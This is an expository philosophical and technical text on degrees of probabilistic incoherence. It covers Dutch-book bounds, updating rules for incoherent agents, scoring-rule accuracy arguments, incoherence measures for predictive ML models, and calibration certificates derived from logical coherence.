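In the lottery example, the agent buys bets on different tickets for 0.2 cents each, and each bet pays $1 if its ticket wins. After 500 bets it has paid $1, and the most it can get back is $1. One more bet would make a loss certain, so it refuses. It now breaks even if one of its 500 tickets wins and loses the full $1 otherwise. Because the tickets are equally likely to win, its bets are worth only 50 cents, so it has avoided a sure loss but still has an expected loss of half the money it spent.

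The agent's position also depends on the order of the offers. Someone with credence 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q will buy whichever bet the bettor offers first and then refuse the other at the same stake. The bettor can therefore choose which side the agent takes. A bettor who knows something about q can exploit this, and the rule against sure losses does not prevent it.

### Repairing credences after a loss

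An agent that becomes fully coherent after its first loss can't lose to another Dutch book on the same propositions. Partial repairs can also limit the agent's total loss. If the agent starts at distance ε from coherence and halves its distance after every loss, and the total stake in each round is S, then its losses are at most εS, εS/2, εS/4 and so on, which add up to no more than 2εS.

But a repair has to reduce the distance for the whole set of credences, and correcting only those used in the last book may not do so. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in "it will rain", 0.6 in "it won't rain" and 0.6 in "it will stay dry", where the last two mean the same thing. After losing 10 cents on the first two, the agent lowers its credence in "it won't rain" to 0.5. That pair is now coherent, but the L1 distance is still 0.1 because "it will stay dry" conflicts with both of the others. The next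 bettor can take another 10 cents. Lowering the credence in rain to 0.4 instead would have made all three credences coherent.

Repairs can also lead to worse decisions, as Konek shows with the man who has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in not-heads. Suppose he knows that the coin lands heads one time in five. The nearest coherent credences by Euclidean distance are 0.5 and 0.5, and moving to them would eliminate his sure loss. But suppose he then has to choose between an option that pays 3 for heads and 4 for not-heads and one that pays −1 for heads and 6 for not-heads. Acting on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he would choose the second option, which is worth 4.6 on average. After the repair he chooses the first, which is worth only 3.8.

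He could just as well have become coherent by raising his credence in not-heads to 0.8, which would have kept the better choice. So the agent's knowledge of an error's source matters more than the size of the repair. De Bona and Staffel similarly conclude that incoherent people should adjust their credences conservatively if they have no idea where the incoherence comes from, but should fix the particular mistake if they discover it, even if that means a larger change.

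Correcting an incoherence isn't always worth the effort. Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967, in a passage quoted by Seidenfeld and colleagues, that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate it to be coherent, which is wasteful if the calculation costs more than the prize. By the theorem, if an agent's largest gap is 0.01 and it will never stake more than $1,000 in total, protection from sure loss is worth at most $10 to it, so that protection alone wouldn't justify spending a week on the correction.

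### The conditions for the guarantee

A guarantee that covers a lifetime of betting needs a fixed, finite set of propositions, including those that come up in later rounds. It also needs a single coherent assignment that is within ε of every price the agent would use if it bought and sold at the same price. If the agent instead buys at h below these prices and sells at h above them, and its stakes across all bettors total at most S, then its sure loss is at most (ε − h)S, or zero if h is at least ε.

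If the limit is on the money at risk instead of the stakes, the errors must be small relative to both c and 1 − c, as in the argument with δ. For conditional credences, ε must limit the violations, not the errors.

The same coherent assignment must also stay close to the agent's credences over time. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in rain on Saturday and 0.6 in no rain, but will swap the two numbers tomorrow whatever happens. Its credences are coherent on both days. A bettor who knows about the change can buy a $1 bet on rain from the agent today for 40 cents and sell it back tomorrow for 60, making a certain profit of 20 cents on a total stake of $2. The profit per dollar staked is therefore $0.10, which matches the agent's distance from the closest single coherent assignment. Assigning 0.5 to both rain and no rain is off by 0.1 on each day, and any other coherent assignment is off by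 more on at least one of them.

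## What happens when an incoherent agent learns?

An agent whose credences are coherent every day may still lose money for certain if a bettor can predict how those credences will change. Yet credences ought to change when evidence arrives, and the usual rule for this is conditionalization. Under this rule, when an agent learns only that B is true, its new credence in A should equal its old credence in A given B. For a coherent agent, the ratio formula gives this as its old credence in "A and B" divided by its old credence in B. An agent with credence 0.4 in "A and B" and 0.8 in B should therefore move to 0.5 in A on learning B.

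### Betting against a plan

David Lewis worked out how to exploit an agent who plans to break this rule, and Paul Teller published the argument in 1973. It uses a Dutch strategy, which is a Dutch book with bets made at different times. The later bets can depend on what the agent has learned.

The Dutch book that De Bona and Staffel built with a conditional bet also works as a Dutch strategy. The agent again has coherent credences of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.8 in B and 0.2 in not-B. This time it will learn whether B is true, and it plans to adopt credence 0.4 in A if it is. In effect, the agent uses its credence in "A and B" without dividing it by its credence in B. The table shows its gains in dollars.

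| Agent's bet | B false | A and B true | B true, A false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, buys a $1 bet on "A and B" for $0.40 | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Today, buys a $0.40 bet on not-B for $0.08 | +0.32 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| After learning B, sells a $1 bet on A for $0.40 | no bet | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Total | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The loss is the error in the plan, 0.1, times the agent's credence in B. If the agent planned to move to 0.6 instead, the bettor could reverse each bet, raise the stake on not-B to 60 cents, and win 8 cents again.

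Without knowing the agent's plan, the bettor can't tell whether the agent's credence will end up above or below 0.5, and so which bets to buy and which to sell. An agent who plans to conditionalize but makes a mistake when updating is also safe from a sure loss, so philosophers usually take the argument to support a rule about plans, not about what the agent eventually does. The argument also assumes that the agent will learn exactly one proposition from a known partition, such as B or not-B.

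### Tolerant conditionalization

The standard argument assumes that the agent starts with coherent credences. If the agent is incoherent, a bettor can use an ordinary Dutch book to guarantee it a loss, whatever it plans to do. We then can't use the existence of a sure loss to tell good plans from bad ones.

Some plans still look better than others. De Bona and Staffel describe two people, Jane and Clara, who both have credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. On learning B, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A and 0.5 in not-A, while Clara plans 0.3 and 0.7. Both plans lead to coherent credences, but Jane's fits better with their current view that A and not-A are equally likely if B is true.

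De Bona and Staffel measure the difference by how much a plan adds to the sure loss. A bet that the bettor will make only if the agent learns B has the same payoffs as a conditional bet made today. We can therefore treat the plan as one more conditional credence and calculate the largest sure loss with stakes of up to $1. For unconditional credences, the largest sure loss is the L1 distance from coherence. An agent's plan incoherence is the largest sure loss with the plan included minus the largest sure loss from its initial credences alone. A plan satisfies tolerant conditionalization if its plan incoherence is zero.

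Jane and Clara's initial credences allow a sure loss of 10 cents, because a bettor can buy the two narrow bets from them for 80 cents and sell them the bet on B for 90. Jane's plan adds nothing to this, but against Clara a bettor can do better:

1. The bettor buys a $1 bet on "B but not A" from Clara for 40 cents, and sells her a 70-cent bet on B for 63 cents. She is now down 23 cents.
2. If B is false, neither bet pays, and she stays down 23 cents.
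3. If she learns B, she collects 70 cents and sells the bettor a $1 bet on A for 30 cents. She is now up 77 cents, but must pay out $1 whether or not A is true.

Clara loses 23 cents in every case, so her plan incoherence is 0.13.

Planning to have any credence in A between 4/9 and 5/9 after learning B would not add to the agent's incoherence. The nearest coherent assignments keep the credence in B at 0.9 and divide the missing 0.1 between "A and B" and "B but not A". Depending on the division, the credence in "A and B" is between 0.4 and 0.5, and dividing by 0.9 gives the range. If an agent starts out coherent, the range is a single value, and tolerant conditionalization is the same as ordinary conditionalization.

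An incoherent agent that satisfies tolerant conditionalization and follows its plans ends up coherent. If it "learns" only a tautology, the rule requires it to move to one of the nearest coherent assignments. One might ask why Clara shouldn't just repair her credences first and then conditionalize. De Bona and Staffel reply that this is advice about procedure, whereas they want a standard for judging a plan however the agent arrived at it.

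An incoherent agent's own conditional credences can be a poor guide to planning. Suppose Clara has a credence of 0.3 in A given B, and plans to move her credence in A to 0.3 if she learns B. Her plan follows ordinary conditionalization, but it adds 13 cents to her sure loss, while a plan to move to 4/9 would add nothing.

### Prices that add no incoherence

About 20 years earlier, Schervish and colleagues had asked a similar question about an agent who has already given incoherent prices for the events in a partition and now has to price one more gamble. They wanted to know which prices would leave the bettor's best rate of gain unchanged.

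Suppose the agent's credences in the events add up to s, which is less than 1, and the new gamble pays xᵢ if event i happens. Let μ be the sum of each payoff times the agent's credence in that event. The rate of gain doesn't rise if the new price is between

μ + (1 − s) × (lowest payoff) and μ + (1 − s) × (highest payoff).

In other words, the agent can assign the missing credence, 1 − s, to any of the events and price the gamble accordingly.

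The range for the rate of loss is narrower. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that you get the lower end by spreading the missing credence evenly over every event except the one with the highest payoff, and the upper end by spreading it evenly over every event except the one with the lowest payoff. If the credences add up to 1, both ranges shrink to μ.

The new gamble can be a conditional bet. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 that each of the three runners in a race will win, and has to price a $1 bet on the third runner that is called off if the second one wins. The credences add up to 0.8, and the price depends on how the agent assigns the missing 0.2.

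| Runner who gets the missing 0.2 | Credences after the change | Price of the conditional bet |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 |
| Second | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3/0.5 = 0.60 |
| Third | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 |

Any price from 0.43 to 0.71 keeps the rate of gain the same, and any price from 0.50 to 0.67 keeps the rate of loss the same. Applying the ratio formula directly to the incoherent credences gives 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.60, which is in both ranges. Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that "You don't have to be coherent to like Bayes' rule!" The formula's price falls in both ranges because the formula uses only the credences in the first and third runners, so it gives the price we would get by assigning all the missing credence to the second runner, whose victory cancels the bet.

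The ratio formula can fail when an incoherent agent has a separate credence in the condition, because that credence may differ from the total of its credences in the ways the condition can be true. De Bona and Staffel give the example of credences of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.2 in not-B. Dividing 0.4 by 0.9 gives 4/9, but planning to adopt that credence in A on learning B would add about 4 cents to the sure loss. The single nearest coherent assignment lowers the credence in B to 0.8, so the agent should plan on a credence of 0.5. Dividing 0.4 by the total, 0.4 + 0.4, gives this answer.

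Learning can also remove incoherence over time. A random point in a circle lands inside the largest square that fits in the circle with probability 2/π. An agent who doesn't know the digits of pi might spread its credence evenly over all the values this probability could have, which is incoherent because 2/π is a fixed number. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps observing random points and updating by Bayes' rule, its credences concentrate on the true value and its incoherence, by the neutral measure, falls to zero. The result requires the agent to give every possible value some credence and to have coherent probabilities for the data given each value. The agent therefore learns a mathematical fact by updating incoherent credences, although this is a very inefficient way to calculate pi. The example uses 10¹⁶ points to reach 99.9 percent confidence in the sixth decimal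 digit.

### Can a coin toss change who is more incoherent?

Eventual convergence doesn't mean that every observation helps. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic argues that learning can reverse the ranking of two incoherent agents for no good reason. He proposes a requirement called comparative consistency. If one agent is less incoherent than another before an experiment, and both update diligently, no result should make the first agent more incoherent than the second. Otherwise, how we judge their rationality would depend on luck.

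His example involves a coin with an unknown chance θ of landing tails. Two agents, here called Ada and Ben, each spread credence over the values of θ from 0 to 1, and the total (the area under the curve) should be 1. Ada strongly suspects a bias toward tails, while Ben suspects a bias but has no view about its direction. After one toss, each agent multiplies their credence in each value of θ by the probability of the result given that value, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads.

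| | Ada's credences | Ada's total | Ben's credences | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1/(1 − θ) | infinite | 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | 3.14 |
| After tails | θ/(1 − θ) | infinite | √(θ/(1 − θ)) | 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | 1 | √((1 − θ)/θ) | 1.57 |

Before the toss, Ada is much more incoherent than Ben. She still is if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, she becomes perfectly coherent and Ben doesn't, although neither has reasoned better or worse than if it had landed tails.

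One could reply that Ada and Ben have left out the last step of Bayes' rule, dividing by the new total. Without this step, even a coherent agent seems to become incoherent. Someone who starts with credence spread evenly over θ has a total of 1 before the toss and 1/2 afterwards, whichever way the coin lands. Dividing by the new total makes Ben coherent after either result and Ada coherent after heads.

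Babic deliberately left out the step of dividing by the total because, he says, it would erase any incoherence of this kind and leave nothing to grade. Ada also can't repair her credences before the toss, because dividing an infinite total by a finite number never gives 1. Statisticians often use such "improper" starting points and get sensible results. Banning them would rule out some natural ways of representing ignorance, such as spreading credence evenly over every possible value of the log odds of tails, ln(θ/(1 − θ)). The total is then infinite because the log odds can be any number, positive or negative.

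De Bona and Staffel accept that incoherent agents need a different updating rule, and propose tolerant conditionalization. Two agents who follow it both end up coherent, so luck can't reverse their ranking. Degrees still matter for agents who don't follow the rule, because their plans can differ in plan incoherence. This seems a good answer for agents like Jane and Clara. It doesn't help Ada, who is infinitely far from every coherent assignment and so has no nearest one to plan from, but she isn't a good example of an approximately coherent agent.

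A defender could also say that degrees of incoherence describe credences at one time, so we have no reason to expect a ranking to survive new evidence. Babic answers that the problem also arises at a single time, if we compare Ada's and Ben's credences given heads with their credences given tails. In any case, his objection does not affect the betting results. He finds the argument that less incoherence means smaller Dutch-book losses "compelling", and disputes only the accuracy-based claim that less incoherent credences are better as beliefs.

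### How much can a bettor take from one update?

Most machine-learning models don't update by exact conditionalization, often because the calculation would be too difficult. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* applies a test that uses only a model's own forecasts. A model passes if its current forecast equals the average of the forecasts it would make after seeing each possible set of new data, weighted by the probability it assigns to that data.

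Suppose a weather model gives rain a probability of 0.6. It is about to receive a barometer reading, which it thinks is equally likely to be low or high. After a low reading it would give rain a probability of 0.8, and after a high one 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the current forecast and the expected later one differ by 0.1. This difference is the total variation distance, D. If the model prices bets by its forecasts and starts with $1.10, a bettor can exploit it with three trades:

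1. Before the reading, the bettor sells the model a $1 bet on rain for 60 cents.
2. At the same time, the bettor buys a contract from the model for 50 cents. The contract pays whatever price the model will put on the rain bet after the reading, either 80 or 20 cents.
3. After the reading, the model pays out on this contract, and the bettor buys a $1 bet on rain from the model at the new price.

The model has $1.00 after the first two trades. The two payments in the last step are equal, and the two bets on rain cancel out, so it finishes with $1.00 whatever the barometer reads and whether or not it rains. It has lost 10 cents of its original $1.10, or about 9 percent. This matches D/(1 + D), the formula for the largest sure loss as a share of initial wealth.

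The formula depends on a liability limit. The model must always have enough money to cover the largest possible payments on everything it has sold, without counting offsetting bets it holds. Here it has exactly $1.00 when it sells the last $1 bet, so the stakes can't be larger.

To see why no other set of trades does better, let the initial wealth be 1 and the sure loss L. Every trade is fair under the model's forecast at the time. Suppose we average the model's final wealth using its expected later forecast. Only the early bets on rain can change this average, because the model priced them using its current forecast. The value of those bets differs between the two forecasts by at most D times the gap between their best and worst payoffs. The liability limit keeps that gap to at most 1 − L. So L is at most D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D).

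A bettor can therefore force a slightly incoherent agent to lose only a small share of its money from a single update. If D is 0.01, the bettor can be sure of taking at most about 1 percent, and if D is 1, its largest possible value, at most half. Losses can still build up over repeated updates.

### Incoherence in working models

D is hard to estimate for a complicated model, so the researchers instead simulate many updates, drawing new data from the model's own forecasts and recording how far its prediction moves each time. In a coherent model, these movements average to zero. The incoherence ratio is the square of the average movement, divided by the variance of the movements.

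In the weather example, the forecast moves up by 0.2 or down by 0.4. The average movement is −0.1, and each movement is 0.3 from the average, so the ratio is 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11. If the later forecasts were 0.52 and 0.48 instead, D would still be 0.1 and the largest sure loss would be the same, but the ratio would be 25. The ratio compares systematic drift with the response to the data, so it doesn't measure exploitability. It can rank models only on the same prediction problem.

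The researchers measured a range of models on eight datasets. Exact Bayesian methods had ratios indistinguishable from zero. BART, a Bayesian method that combines many decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.71 on the regression datasets, partly because it reruns a noisy random sampler at every update. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, was the most accurate on seven of the eight, but its ratio on every classification dataset was at least ten times that of a simpler, usually less accurate approximation.

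Incoherence can do harm even when no one is betting, for instance when a model helps choose which data to collect. A standard method picks the data that should most reduce the model's uncertainty about a prediction. One version of the formula starts from the uncertainty in the current forecast, and another starts from the uncertainty in the expected later forecast. For a coherent model, the two are the same. In tests of eight approximate models on 1,000 simulated classification problems, the two versions chose different data in 26 to 80 percent of decisions, depending on the model. The version based on the current forecast gave worse predictions on average.

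Models with higher incoherence ratios generally had more distorted scores for the candidate data, but the ratio didn't predict how large the loss from a changed choice would be. That loss depended mainly on how accurate the model was to begin with. Two of the neural networks had about the same ratio, yet the versions disagreed on 80 percent of decisions for one network and only 26 percent for the other, and the loss per disagreement was almost nine times as large for the first network.

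A simpler experiment kept the model fixed to isolate the effect of incoherence. It used a regression model with a common approximation that ignores correlations between the model's parameters. When the model chose data using the version based on its current forecast, it ended up with worse data than if it had chosen at random. With the other version, the same model did nearly as well as exact Bayesian updating.

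## Is it better to be less incoherent?

The case for reducing incoherence has so far rested on betting losses, which give an agent that never bets little reason to care. Many philosophers now argue that incoherence is also a fault in the beliefs themselves, because for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth, whatever the truth is.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a credence a penalty that depends on whether the proposition is true. Under the Brier score, the penalty for credence x is (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. Under the log score, the penalty is −log x if the proposition is true and −log(1 − x) if it is false. We add up the penalties for all the propositions, and a lower total means greater accuracy.

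Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that someone with credence p in a proposition expects a lower penalty from p than from any other number. The Brier penalty that this person expects from x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when x equals p.

The absolute difference between credence and truth value isn't a proper penalty. Someone with credence 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1, so they have a reason to exaggerate. This penalty can also be lower for incoherent credences than for coherent ones. If exactly one of three runners will win a race, coherent credences of 1/3 in each runner get a total penalty of 4/3 whoever wins, while incoherent credences of 0 in each get a total of 1.

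### Why the nearest coherent credences are more accurate

One credence assignment accuracy-dominates another if it has a lower penalty in every possible world. Under the Brier score, every incoherent assignment has a coherent one that dominates it. The table shows this for the agent with credence 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q, whose nearest coherent credences are 0.45 and 0.55.

| Credences in q and not-q | Brier score if q is true | Brier score if q is false |
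|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.610 | 0.410 |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

In de Finetti's geometric picture, the Brier score is the squared distance from the agent's credences to the actual world. Let c be the agent's credences, p the nearest coherent point and w any world. At p, the angle between the line back to c and the line to w is at least a right angle. If it were smaller, a short step from p toward w would lead to a coherent point closer to c, and p wouldn't be the nearest. By Pythagoras's theorem, with an angle of 90 degrees or more,

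|c − w|² ≥ |c − p|² + |p − w|².

Moving from c to p therefore lowers the Brier score by at least |c − p|² in every world. In the table, this bound is 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005.

Coherent credences are never dominated. A coherent agent expects a lower penalty from its own credences than from any others, which would be impossible if some other credences had a lower penalty in every world.

De Finetti proved that credences avoid sure loss if and only if no other credences have a lower Brier score in every world. He thought of the score as a practical penalty. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce reinterpreted such scores as measures of inaccuracy, which turned the theorem into an argument for coherence that doesn't involve bets. Joel Predd and colleagues extended the theorem in 2009 to every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up penalties over propositions. Some philosophers dispute that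 inaccuracy has to add up in this way. *The Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism without the Additivity assumption* (2020) gives a proof that needs only continuity and strict propriety.

### Going part of the way

An agent that can't become fully coherent can still benefit from becoming less incoherent, if it moves in the right direction. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) shows that any step along the straight line to the nearest coherent credences reduces the agent's incoherence and lowers its inaccuracy in every world. For example, credences of 0.475 and 0.575 are halfway along the line in the table, and their Brier scores are about 0.606 and 0.406.

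The result assumes the score is convex as well as continuous, additive and strictly proper. Convexity means the penalty at a point between two others is never above the corresponding weighted average of their penalties. Since the coherent endpoint has a lower penalty than the starting point in every world, every point in between does too. The distance used to define "nearest" has to match the score. For the Brier score, it is Euclidean distance.

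The same step also reduces the agent's sure loss. Let p be any coherent credences, and suppose the agent moves a fraction λ of the way toward them. Let r be the coherent credences nearest to the agent's original credences under the L1 distance. The point a fraction λ of the way from r to p is coherent, and its distance from the agent's new credences is 1 − λ times the distance from the original credences to r. A halfway move therefore at least halves the largest sure loss with stakes of up to $1. The same argument works for the largest-gap distance. Moving toward the coherent credences nearest by the Brier score makes the agent both more accurate and less exploitable. This is Staffel's answer in *Unsettled Thoughts* to the worry that being slightly incoherent is no better than being very incoherent.

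Other ways of becoming less incoherent lack this guarantee. Suppose q is true, and an agent with credence 0.9 in q and 0.3 in not-q switches to 0.1 and 0.9. The agent is now perfectly coherent, but its Brier score has risen from 0.10 to 1.62.

A guaranteed gain in accuracy can also make an agent more exploitable. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in both q and not-q, and 0.5 in both r and not-r, where r is unrelated to q. If it changes all four credences to 0.625, its Brier score falls from 1.08 to 1.0625 in every world. But its L1 distance from coherence rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so a bettor limited to $1 on each bet can now win 50 cents instead of 40. The Brier score squares each error, so several small errors can add less to it than one large one, while the L1 distance adds differences without squaring them.

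De Bona and Staffel point out that a mismatch between a measure of incoherence and a measure of inaccuracy can be a reason to reject one of them. Anyone who accepts the Brier score and thinks that a guaranteed gain in accuracy should never count as an increase in incoherence has to reject the L1 distance as a measure of incoherence. That is awkward, because Staffel's own swamping examples are a reason to prefer it to the largest gap.

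### The guaranteed accuracy an agent gives up

The conflict disappears if we measure incoherence with the same score as inaccuracy. An agent's degree of incoherence then equals the largest improvement in accuracy the agent could guarantee by changing its credences.

For the Brier score, this degree is the squared Euclidean distance |c − p|². We saw that moving from c to p improves the score by at least this much in every world. No other move can guarantee more. If we weight the worlds by the probabilities in p, the average improvement from moving to another point f is |c − p|² − |f − p|², which is at most |c − p|², so the improvement is at most |c − p|² in at least one world. A similar theorem holds for every continuous, additive, strictly proper score, whether or not it is convex.

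By this measure, an agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.6 gives up 0.005 of guaranteed accuracy, and Konek's man, with credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in not-heads, gives up 0.18. An assignment with a lower penalty than another in every world is therefore less incoherent. But a less incoherent assignment need not have a lower penalty in every world, as the switch from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.1 and 0.9 shows.

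To conclude that it is always better to be less incoherent, we need the further principle that an agent is in some sense better off, as a believer, if it gives up less guaranteed accuracy. This principle has some intuitive appeal. Suppose one investor turns down a fund certain to earn $90 more than the one they chose, and another turns down a fund certain to earn $1 more. The first investor seems to have made the worse mistake, even if they happen to end up richer.

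Nobody has a conclusive argument for the principle, and Babic objects to comparisons of this kind on grounds of luck and updating. The principle is most plausible as a claim about avoidable loss of accuracy, since an agent with no such loss can still be badly wrong.

### Better for certain, but worse on the evidence

The man in Konek's example knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. Moving to 0.5 in each would let him escape the Dutch book and would lower his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands, but he would then make a worse choice. The next table compares some other credences he could adopt, using the known chance to calculate his expected score.

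| Credences in heads and not-heads | Sure loss on a total stake of $1 | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | $0.30 | 0.68 |
| 0.35, 0.35 | $0.15 | 0.545 |
| 0.2, 0.5 | $0.15 | 0.41 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2, 0.794 | $0.003 | 0.32 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |

Suppose someone has incoherent credences in a proposition and its negation, and knows that their chances are 0.2 and 0.8. Moving his credences halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 would reduce his sure loss as much as moving them halfway to 0.2 and 0.8, but he should expect the move toward the known chances to make him much more accurate. Credences of 0.2 and 0.794 are also far better than 0.5 and 0.5, even though they leave him open to a Dutch book and 0.5 and 0.5 do not.

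The best credences, 0.2 and 0.8, don't dominate his present ones. If the coin lands heads, switching to them raises his Brier score from 0.68 to 1.28. Joyce concluded that dominance reveals what is wrong with the man's credences but doesn't determine what he should believe instead. Credences can score better than his however the coin lands and still not be the ones he should adopt.

The same reasoning explains why the move to 0.5 and 0.5 leads to a worse choice. When two options depend on whether the coin lands heads, there is usually a threshold credence at which the better option changes. In Konek's example the threshold is 1/3, and the man's credence of 0.2 in heads is on the same side of it as the chance, while 0.5 is on the other side. Since other choices have other thresholds, only a credence equal to the chance is on the right side every time. Moving a credence closer to the chance,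 without passing it, never leads to a choice that is worse on average.

Staffel had already limited her claim in *Unsettled Thoughts*, before she responded to Konek in *Replies to Fitelson and Konek* (2022). Her theory evaluates credences, and she wrote that on its own it "cannot (and is not intended to)" determine how particular people should change theirs. Konek acknowledges this, so the coin example doesn't refute her theorems. The more serious part of his objection is that the size of a sure loss is a bad measure of how useful credences are. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, and so equally safe from Dutch books, but the forecaster's credences are a much better guide to action.

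### Scoring rules for decisions

Konek also proposes measuring practical value with scoring rules, building on work by Schervish and others. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet that pays $1 if a proposition is true, at a price t chosen at random between 0 and 1, and the agent buys if its credence x is above t. If the proposition is true, the agent misses a profit of 1 − t whenever t is above x, for an average loss of (1 − x)²/2. If the proposition is false, the agent loses t whenever t is below x, for an average loss of x²/2. These losses are exactly half the Brier score. Other assumptions about which prices are likely give other strictly proper scores. For example, the log score gives extra weight to prices near 0 and 1.

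Since practical value is now a strictly proper score, the dominance theorem applies to it. For any incoherent agent, there are coherent credences that would, in every world, guide its choices better on average over the decisions it might face. This seems a better account of practical value than sure loss because it covers ordinary decisions, not just bets against someone looking for a Dutch book.

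The drawback is that if we measure accuracy and decisions with different scores, there may be no single step that is certain to improve both. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation. We measure its decisions with the log score and its accuracy with the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. A small step is certain to improve the log score only if it lowers the 0.9 by between 0.5 and 1.125 times as much as it lowers the 0.2. It is certain to improve the spherical score only if that ratio is between about 1.18 and 2.65, so no small step is certain to improve both. The range for the Brier score is about 0.89 to 2, which overlaps both of the others, so some steps are certain to improve the Brier and log scores together, and others the Brier and spherical scores.

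Konek therefore assumes that the two scores are similar enough, and he admits he has no full defense of this assumption. The practical score depends on which decisions the agent is likely to face, so the assumption might hold in one situation and fail in another. His proof also covers only a proposition and its negation, and his measure counts only choices between two options. Staffel's result about sure losses is more general but guarantees a narrower benefit.

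### Can trying to be coherent make people less accurate?

The theorems compare finished sets of credences and don't cover how people arrive at them. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that thinkers with limited time often have to choose between methods that make their beliefs more coherent and methods that make their beliefs more accurate.

One of his cases is about judging which of two cities is larger. A simple rule compares the cities on the most informative clue, such as whether they have an airport, and moves to the next clue only if there is a tie. It never produces a circle of judgments, but it lets one clue outweigh all the others. A more careful rule keeps going until one city is ahead by two clues. This would often be more accurate, but it can go wrong with cities like these:

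| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Under the careful rule, A is larger than B because it wins the last three clues after losing one. B is larger than C for a similar reason. But C is larger than A because it wins the first two clues, which ends the comparison.

Thorstad describes a similar problem in buying a car. Someone who always buys the cheapest automatic car is consistent, but might accept a much less safe car to save a few dollars. A buyer who ignores price differences under $1,000 and then compares safety ratings usually does better. But this buyer might choose a $19,000 car with four stars over an $18,600 car with two and a half, and the $18,600 car over a $17,800 car with one star. They might then choose the $17,800 car over the $19,000 one, because those prices differ by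 more than $1,000.

Using several methods can also lead to conflicting judgments. Suppose you buy cereal for your Aunt Edna. You think hard once about which brand she would prefer, then rely on memory until it seems time to think again. Meanwhile, her brand's boxes shrink and its price rises. When you reconsider, you decide that she would now prefer the other brand, although nothing has changed since last week, when you judged the opposite from memory. If you had applied a crude rule every week, such as comparing only quality, you would have been consistent but kept buying the wrong cereal.

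For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate in every world, so one might object that incoherence can't be what makes a method accurate. Thorstad accepts the theorem but replies that people can't simply pick the better credences. To become more coherent, they have to change how they think, which may lose more accuracy than it gains.

Suppose q is true, and a careful method leads to credence 0.85 in q and 0.25 in not-q, for a Brier score of 0.085. The nearest coherent credences, 0.8 and 0.2, would score 0.080. A crude method that always gives 0.5 to both is also coherent, but scores 0.5. Making the careful method's credences coherent would improve the score by 0.005, while switching to the crude method would worsen it by 0.415.

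A defender of coherence can best reply that people should use the more accurate method and then repair its results where they can. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but doubts that coherence should take complete priority even at that stage, and a full repair is often too much work. His cases show that choosing a way of thinking for its coherence can be a mistake. They are weaker evidence that the trade-off is common, because they are invented and don't measure anyone's accuracy. He grants that a general demonstration would be very difficult. Most of his cases also involve choices or yes-or-no judgments, which the theorems about credences don't directly cover.

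### Finding errors without knowing the answers

Incoherence can also reveal errors before anyone knows the truth. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that, for example, 80 percent of the statements to which it gives probability 0.8 are true. Checking this normally requires knowing which statements are true. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (October 2026) proves that the probabilities alone can show that a predictor's calibration error is at least a certain size.

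The calibration error for a question is the average gap between the predictor's answer and how often the statement is true when the predictor gives that answer. Suppose we ask about A and not-A for many different inputs, and the answers to both questions average 0.8. The true frequencies of A and not-A add up to 1, but the average answers add up to 1.6. The errors on the two questions must therefore add up to at least 0.6, an average of at least 0.3 per question. In general, the average calibration error over the questions is at least the L1 distance from the average answers to coherence, divided by the number of questions.

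A bettor can sometimes prove more by varying the stakes. The stake on each question may depend only on the answer to that question, and the bettor counts the profit in the worst possible world for each input. If the answers take finitely many values, the largest average profit per question equals the smallest calibration error consistent with them. In the example below, the four pairs of answers are equally common.

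| Answer on A | Answer on not-A | Bettor's trades, at $1 each | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Buys A | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Sells A | 0 |
| 0 | 0.75 | Buys A and not-A | $0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | Sells A and not-A | $0.25 |

The average answers are 0.5 and 0.5, so the simpler test finds nothing. But the bettor makes an average of 12.5 cents on the two questions, which proves a calibration error of at least 0.0625 per question. The average L1 distance from coherence is 0.1875 per question, three times as large, so using it would overstate the calibration error that the answers prove. The pairs in the top two rows are incoherent, but a calibrated predictor could give them. For example, if A is true exactly when the answer on A is 1, then not-A is true in half of the cases where its answer is 0.5.

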